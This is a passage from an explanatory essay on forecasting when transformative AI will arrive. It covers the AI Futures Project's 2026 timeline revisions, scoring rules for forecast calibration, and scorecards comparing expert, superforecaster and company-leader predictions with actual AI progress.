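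Some articles also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The model's website opened with dates based on Lifland's inputs, which were later than Kokotajlo's dates. A note on the page explained this, but the Project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. It also accepted part of the blame for the other confusion, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

Critics also complained about the title. *AI 2027* reads like a prediction for 2027, and it is awkward to grade if its authors say they expected slower progress. The authors answered that they had never been confident in 2027 and had stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario. The scenario was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. After the articles appeared, they added a paragraph to the foreword to make this clearer. Their reply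 is accurate, but a title with a year and no probability was likely to reach more people than the qualifications did.

A scenario also tends to arrive at an improbably early date when its author chooses the most plausible next event at each step. For example, if a scenario has four independent stages, the length of each might follow a gamma distribution with a most likely value of three months and an average of six. Using the most likely length for every stage gives a total of 12 months. But the most likely total is 21 months, because each stage has more room to overrun than to finish early. The chance of completing all four within 12 months is only 5%.

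### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026 and moved its forecasts earlier in each. Most of its dates are for the Automated Coder (AC), but the November forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must also match the best human researchers' judgement.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
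| April | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the main reason for the earlier dates was the faster trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Its medians for both TED-AI and AC moved about a year and a half earlier.

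Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate their work sooner than the Project expected. The Project gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

Kokotajlo's median date for AC moved about seven and a half months earlier between April and August, a larger change than Lifland and colleagues suggested when they described their August forecasts as only slightly earlier. His median was about 27 months away in April and 15 months away in August, and four and a half months of that 12-month difference were due to the passage of time.

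Part of that revision may come from a change in the question. The AI Futures Project had begun to assume the fastest technically feasible pace in all its dates, so anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would have given an earlier date for that reason alone. The forecasting model also now includes a company's need to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very rapid takeoff after AC less likely.

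### The November forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR released its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues published "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They all now expected SAR to arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. On that assumption, their 10% dates for TED-AI must fall before 2028, at most about 13 months after the post.

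METR's report was the biggest influence. The team calculated that AI's contribution alone would bring overall progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. A reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches the same figure only around April 2027, about five months later. This comparison uses a single quantity, whereas the slower pace the team had estimated in August was an average over many predictions.

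To turn the speed-up into a date, they tried several methods:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extension of AI's recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| A trend in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
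| A trend in the share of its research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| A trend in staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date also depends on the speed-up the model assumes for the spring. Keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because those runs grow more slowly than most of the runs that match only November. The taste and staff-estimate methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But staff may overestimate their uplift, which would make the staff-estimate date too early.

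The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them rely on numbers from one company, either directly or through METR. The Project also acknowledges that the 1.7 figure has less public evidence behind it than the trend in benchmark scores does, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, METR's range for the increase in Anthropic's overall pace, 1.3-fold to threefold, would put the figure between about 1.2 and 2.6.

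Other people revised their views at the same time, though often without giving a date or probability comparable to the Project's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that AI would cause mass deaths or overthrow the government within six months. Christiano's statement and Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year are not medians, and Christiano's concerns a disaster rather than a capability. The magazine adds that most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

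### "Too much updating"

Zvi Mowshowitz had expected something like METR's result, but thought the reaction to it went too far. On his blog, thezvi, he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He objects that people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as one serious possibility.

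He also thinks that many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. He had already written in *AI #194*, as thezvi, that catching up explained only part of the excessive updating.

The numerical disagreement is fairly small. A forecaster at 45% and one at 55% would disagree about whether "likely in 2027" is accurate, but they should prepare in much the same way. The dates by which they see a 10% chance would probably be months apart at most. The criticism that the revisions were overdue is more serious, because it suggests that the August forecasts were wrong given what people already knew.

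### A test for foreseeable revisions

A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. If Lifland expects next month's news to raise his probability of arrival by 2030, he has a reason to raise it today. For any fixed date *d*, his present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities he might hold later:

P_now(*T* ≤ *d*) = E[P_later(*T* ≤ *d*)]

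The rule covers probabilities for a fixed date. Medians and 10% dates don't obey it, because they move later whenever time passes without arrival.

The rule also implies that a forecaster who starts at *p* should have at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher probability *q*. If forecasts that start at 10% reach 50% more than one time in five, and those 50% forecasts are right half the time, the event happens in more than 10% of cases, so the starting figure was too low.

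Lifland's probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 was a little above 10% in 2021, 20% in July 2022 and just above 50% in January 2026, when his median arrival date was January 2035. A well-calibrated forecaster who started near 10% would later reach 50% only about one time in five. The rise is mild evidence that Lifland started too low. He said much the same about 2022, writing that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

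The end of 2030 is a better date for following Kokotajlo's forecasts. He put the chance of arrival by then at about 50% in November 2020, well over 50% while his median was 2027, and about 50% again by January 2026. Anyone who expected his dates to keep getting earlier, based on his forecasts from 2020 to 2022, would have been wrong throughout 2025. The subtitle of the April 2026 update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", fairly describes his record.

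Both series are less exact because their milestones changed. Lifland's 2021 and 2022 figures are for transformative AI, and his later ones are for TED-AI. Kokotajlo's 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome, and which could come before or after TED-AI. Lifland's 2020 median of 2041 was for "weakly general AI", a much easier milestone than transformative AI, so his 2021 median of 2060 for transformative AI doesn't mean he now expected the same milestone much later. Part of Cotra's ten-year move in 2022 came from her adopting a lower bar rather than from news about AI.

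Forecasters' reasons for revising their dates can be more informative than the dates themselves. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought the field selected for people who held them. In 2024 he moved his own dates earlier, partly because he was spending time with such people. He could have predicted this influence, and he should have resisted it unless they had good arguments, which he could have looked for sooner. His July 2025 revision is easier to defend, because he had set his April forecast later than his model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and people had since found some.

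The same test helps assess Mowshowitz's charge about November. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of SAR arriving by the end of 2027 at 60% if an outside study found that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's progress, and at 10% if it did not. If the forecaster thought such a finding 80% likely, their forecast before the study should already have been 50%, and the finding would raise it by only ten points. If they thought it 4% likely, their forecast should have been 12%, and the same finding would raise it by 48 points.

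Mowshowitz resembles the first person, and the AI Futures Project's model resembles the second. In August there was still a reasonable case for a low figure. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled its pace, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times this year. But 4% left little room for error about a quantity nobody had measured well. By late September, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so forecasters could have made part of November's revision six weeks earlier.

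## How is calibration judged before the event has happened?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of rain forecasts a year, so anyone can check how often it rained on the days given a 10% chance. Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked this way, because it can arrive only once and hasn't yet. Researchers instead score forecasters on questions that have since been resolved, such as benchmark results and company revenues. They then have to decide how far those scores apply to forecasts of transformative AI.

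### A penalty for wrong dates

The standard way to score a quantile is the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. If a forecaster's 10% date is *q* and the event happens at *T*, the penalty is

0.9 × (*q* − *T*) if the event comes before the date

0.1 × (*T* − *q*) if it comes after

A forecaster who names 2030 receives a penalty of 2.7 points if the event happens in 2027 and one point if it happens in 2040.

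This rule rewards honesty. Suppose the forecaster moves the stated date one year later. If the event comes before the date, the penalty grows by 0.9, and if it comes after, the penalty shrinks by 0.1. For a small move, the expected change per year is

0.9 × *F*(*q*) − 0.1 × (1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − 0.1

where *F*(*q*) is the probability the forecaster really gives to arrival by *q*. While that probability is below 10%, a later date lowers the expected penalty. Once it is above 10%, a later date raises it. The best date to state is therefore the true 10% date. The same arithmetic sets the target date for safeguards when a year of lateness is nine times as bad as a year of being ready too soon.

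If a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, the date they should give for a 10% chance of arrival is two years away.

| Stated 10% date | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Today | 1.00 |
| 2 years away | 0.90 |
| 5 years away | 1.13 |
| 10 years away | 2.50 |

Honest forecasts score better only on average. The forecaster who exaggerates and says "today" has an expected loss only 0.1 higher than the honest forecaster's, a difference too small to detect from a single event.

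The score also isn't final until the event happens. In 2016, AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers put the 10% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at about 2025. Suppose another forecast had put it at 2040. So far the survey's date has a penalty of about 0.2 points and the other date has none, but if HLMI arrives in 2035, the penalties will be 1 point for the survey and 4.5 for the other forecast. The survey's date scores better if HLMI arrives before the middle of 2038. If HLMI never arrives, both penalties will grow forever, so anyone using the rule needs to set a cut-off date in advance.

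### How little a passed date proves

A quicker test compares the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by some date and a critic gave 1%. If the date passes without arrival, the forecaster had given that outcome 90% and the critic 99%. The evidence then favours the critic by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. If transformative AI had arrived by that date, the evidence would have favoured the forecaster by 10 to 1.

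An observer who starts out finding the forecaster and the critic equally credible should give the critic a 52% chance of being right if the date passes without an arrival, and the forecaster a 91% chance if the arrival comes by then. About 25 such dates, for 25 unrelated events, would have to pass before the critic led by 10 to 1. Even a critic who called arrival impossible would gain only 1.11 to 1 from one passed date.

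The 2016 survey is in roughly this position. Its date has passed, and machines do not yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. That counts against the pooled forecast by at most 1.11 to 1, and it hardly affects the survey's median of 2061.

A date that passes without transformative AI counts most against the respondents who were most confident of an early arrival. In a made-up version of the survey, one respondent in five gives a 50% chance by 2025 and the rest give none, for an average of 10%. If 2025 passes without the event, the weight on the early group should fall from 20% to 11%. It would be fair to trust that group less, but the pooled 10% could still have been a good forecast.

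A well-calibrated forecaster who gives early dates a 10% chance will look wrong nine times out of ten. A critic of these forecasts gains a little each time a date passes without transformative AI, but one arrival would outweigh about two dozen of those gains.

### One event, many forecasts

If 100 people each give HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, they are all forecasting the same event and share one outcome. Calibration therefore doesn't mean that ten of them turn out to be right, and 100 such forecasts test it no better than one.

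One person's successive dates have the same problem. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gave a 10% chance of arrival during 2027 and a 28% chance by January 2029. If nothing has arrived by then, he will not have failed two independent tests, because both probabilities concern the same event.

Forecasts of different events can also be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and laboratories have overlapping social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. They also cite an older analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". But most of those predictions were informal and had fuzzy targets, so the result is weak evidence about people who publish full distributions today.

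*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the general difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The methods used to judge calibration before the event are all attempts to find such proxies.

### A tournament with 38 answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

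| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results together favour the experts by somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and about 65 to 1. The higher figure assumes that the results were independent, which they were not, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The lower figure comes from the Olympiad result alone, and would apply if that result, the hardest of the four, guaranteed the other three. However strongly the results favour the experts, both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

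The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions in the tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why the experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology.

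Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This modestly supports using trend-based models for AI timelines, although many of the tournament's questions concerned slow-moving quantities that suit such methods.

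One open question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, closely resembles the 10%-against-1% example. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The likelihood ratio will favor the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, and the experts by 9 to 1 if he does.

### Panels and surveys on shorter questions

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel can be checked sooner. In November and December 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

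The set had only 15 problems, so a five-year forecast that proved wrong within weeks is not as bad as it looks. According to a note under the institute's post, earlier models had already solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two problems.

In a second case, which does not depend on such a small test, the panel's experts in spring 2026 expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year.

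Neither case tests calibration fully, because each compares an outcome with a median. A survey by the AI Digest, an educational project, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year, and some of them also gave 80% intervals. Such an interval leaves a 10% chance of a result above its upper end, so a result that high is equivalent to a milestone arriving before the 10% date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes.

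| Question | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
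| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the ideal of 80%. But the intervals covered only seven questions, and more than 40% of those on revenue missed, probably mostly because they ended too low, which should have happened only about 10% of the time. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result upwards after publishing, and it may not have recalculated the share of intervals that contained the result.

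The respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the research-related benchmarks slightly less accurately than those with later dates, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Forecasters' accuracy about 2025 was therefore no useful guide to whose HLMI dates were right.

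### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd made a broader comparison, checking forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. He had made some of his own forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

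| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
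| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% by December 2027 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Mathematicians have not yet validated the last result, and doing so could take years. Todd argues that even without it, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which hardly anyone had predicted.

He ranks superforecasters and the general public as the furthest behind events, with AI experts somewhat closer. Company leaders were the only group he found mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In his own formal forecasts, three results fell inside his intervals and two came much faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals on unrelated questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

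Todd traces most of his misses to one mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. His misses on several benchmarks are therefore closer to one repeated error than to several separate ones. He says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

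His second mistake was about scale. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score to go from 10% to 12% will predict progress that is far too slow, even if they think they are extending the trend.

Some outcomes did not exceed the forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd also predicted revenue of $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic.

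The scorecard is useful because it compares different groups against the same events. But Todd chose the questions after seeing many of the answers, and he graded his own work. The 18 months were also entirely a period of fast progress, so anyone who expected faster progress was bound to do well.

### How fast did *AI 2027* come true?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario made dozens of dated predictions, so the project could compare actual progress with the scenario's schedule. A pace of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means it takes twice as long. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

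The figure depends on how the predictions are aggregated. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives aggregates over categories that range from 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but its authors consider this approach a worse indicator because it gives more weight to categories with more predictions.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected it to come even later, because growth in compute and in the number of human researchers would slow down. By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Applying that range to the whole scenario puts the start of the takeoff between about March and October 2027.

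Critics objected that the average gives too little weight to uplift. The scenario's plot depends on uplift far more than on data-centre construction or benchmark scores, and the authors graded it at only 17%. One of them replied that this grade was arguably too harsh. The AI Futures Project explained that in early 2025 it had overestimated how much AI was already helping, so its estimate of uplift for the end of 2025 only matched what it had once assumed for the start of the year. Uplift had grown substantially, but from a lower base. This is a fair defence of the predicted growth but not of the dates, because a lower starting level leaves more growth to come.

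The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion. Giving revenue more weight in the grade would therefore make the scenario look too slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would instead give more weight to real research tasks, where he thinks the original scenario greatly overestimated what AI can do.

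People disagreed about the accuracy of even the simplest predictions. The scenario expected AI to score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) said these results were about a month late and called the forecast remarkably accurate. A reader replied that the scenario needed SWE-bench scores to rise 15 points in five months, but they had risen 12 points in six, which is two-thirds of the predicted pace. Both descriptions are consistent with the scores because a month is a large part of a five-month forecast.

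The OSWorld comparison also used a newer version of the benchmark. On that version, one model scored eight points higher than on the original, and another scored seven points lower.

A sceptic in the same discussion found the 2025 predictions unremarkable and expected to disagree with the scenario only from the start of 2027, when its AI begins to automate research. If both sides predicted much the same for 2025, that year's results could not show which side was right. The scenario's authors have also said that it was faster than their medians, though close to most of their modes, so progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace would not by itself mean that their forecasts had failed.

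### Deadlines set by company leaders

Heads of AI companies often name a year, which makes their predictions easy to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, tracks 12 prominent predictions. By mid-August 2026 it had graded one as a hit and four as misses.

Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The hit was AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad.

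This is weak evidence about anyone's calibration. The ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest claims, there are only five of them, and most came without a probability. "Join the workforce" could also mean almost anything from a few pilot projects to millions of replaced employees.

The record also looks different when predictions are scored by how late they were. Todd found that events which company leaders predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Counting only hits and misses treats a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that never comes true, and that difference matters a lot to someone preparing for early arrival. A leader whose predictions are consistently a year too early still gives useful warning, and a forecaster can adjust for a steady delay. But a delay measured on predictions for the next six months may not hold for harder ones.

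### From benchmarks to transformation

The tournament offers the most direct test of whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so the most accurate quarter did not share a distinctive view of the future that others could adopt.

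A date for transformative AI depends on at least two judgements: how fast measured abilities will improve, and what those abilities will lead to. The writer Richard Hanania makes this distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He argues that people who predicted AI would get much better very quickly have clearly been right, but he asks where the economic growth and the lost jobs are.

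Benchmark results may not show whose forecast of transformative AI is better. In a hypothetical example, Anna gives AI a 50% chance of mastering a benchmark this year, and Ben gives it 10%. Anna sees a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030 if AI masters the benchmark and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Ben puts those chances at 5% and 1%.

| | Chance by 2030, before the result | Chance by 2030, after AI masters the benchmark |
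|---|---|---|
| Anna | 22.5% | 40% |
| Ben | 1.4% | 5% |

The benchmark result favours Anna by 5 to 1, and both move their dates earlier. But the result does not test her 40% against his 5%. Anna's 10% date is still before 2030, and Ben's is still after it.

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of this second judgement. The survey asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what acceleration and what effects on society they would expect in several hypothetical situations. Recording what people would conclude from a result before it arrives makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards.

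Some forecasts of real-world measures can already be checked. In the AI Digest survey, people forecast most benchmarks well, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue and overestimated public concern threefold. The rapid growth in revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful and that benchmark gains mean something outside the tests, but it doesn't show that AI can transform the economy or replace researchers.

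### Should past underestimates bring dates forward?

If forecasters keep expecting progress to be slower than it is, it makes sense to move their dates earlier only when those dates still rely on the slow assumption. A forecaster who has already replaced that assumption, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025, would be correcting twice for the same error, which would make the new date too early.

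The direction of the error also depends on the group. Superforecasters and most researchers underestimated how fast benchmark scores would improve. *AI 2027* and company leaders mostly forecast faster progress than occurred, and HLMI had not arrived by the early date in the 2016 survey. Subtracting several years from every forecast would make those that were already too early worse.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the remaining path resembles the part people misjudged. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to need two years to master a benchmark, and it took one. The forecaster's 10% date for transformative AI is six years away. If the whole path will go twice as fast as expected, the date moves to three years away. If only half the path consists of skills like those the benchmark tests, and the rest depends on something else, such as research judgement, the date moves to four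 and a half years away. If the forecast already started from AI's current abilities and growth rate, the date may not need to change.

The record of underestimates supports generally leaving more room for fast progress. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and more than 40% of the revenue intervals did not contain the actual figure. Forecasters whose distributions are that narrow on the fast side would also tend to put their 10% dates too late, even if their medians were about right.

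### Choosing what to score

Almost any camp of forecasters can look good in hindsight. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Todd credits him for it. But many public figures make bold predictions. If 200 people each make one with a 1% chance of coming true, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be right by luck. Schmidt's forecast is stronger evidence of good judgement if his other predictions from that time also did well.

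The best protection is to fix the questions and the scoring before the answers exist, as the tournament and the AI Digest survey did. A partial remedy is to say in advance what would change a grade. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each grade. It grades three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

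Fixed questions can still fail if their terms are vague or the world changes. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then removed the category, so nobody could score the answers. The tournament's AGI question depends on the opinion of one philosopher. Using a panel spreads that responsibility but creates other problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes one of them, the confusion of vote shares with probabilities.

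Bets require people to agree on terms, and they make exaggeration costly. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and a critic gives it 1%, they could bet at odds that imply 5%, with the forecaster putting up $5 against the critic's $95. By their own estimates, the forecaster expects to gain $5 and the critic $4, so both should accept.

If the bet is on transformative AI, though, the forecaster would collect the winnings only in a world where money may have lost much of its value, or where nobody is alive to pay. One solution is for the critic to pay the forecaster $100 now, which the forecaster repays with a premium after five years unless transformative AI has arrived. Leaving ordinary interest aside, the forecaster expects to break even if the repayment is $111, and the critic expects to break even if it is $101. Both expect to gain from any repayment between those amounts.

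That range is too narrow to be much use. An extra $11 over five years is about 2% a year, which is less than the usual difference between what people pay to borrow and what they earn on savings. Two people who disagree tenfold about a 10% date might reasonably decline to bet. The same arrangement works better for a median, since someone who sees a 50% chance of arrival within five years would break even repaying $200, or about 15% a year. Bets on benchmarks and revenue avoid the payment problem, but they test only forecasts that can already be scored in surveys.
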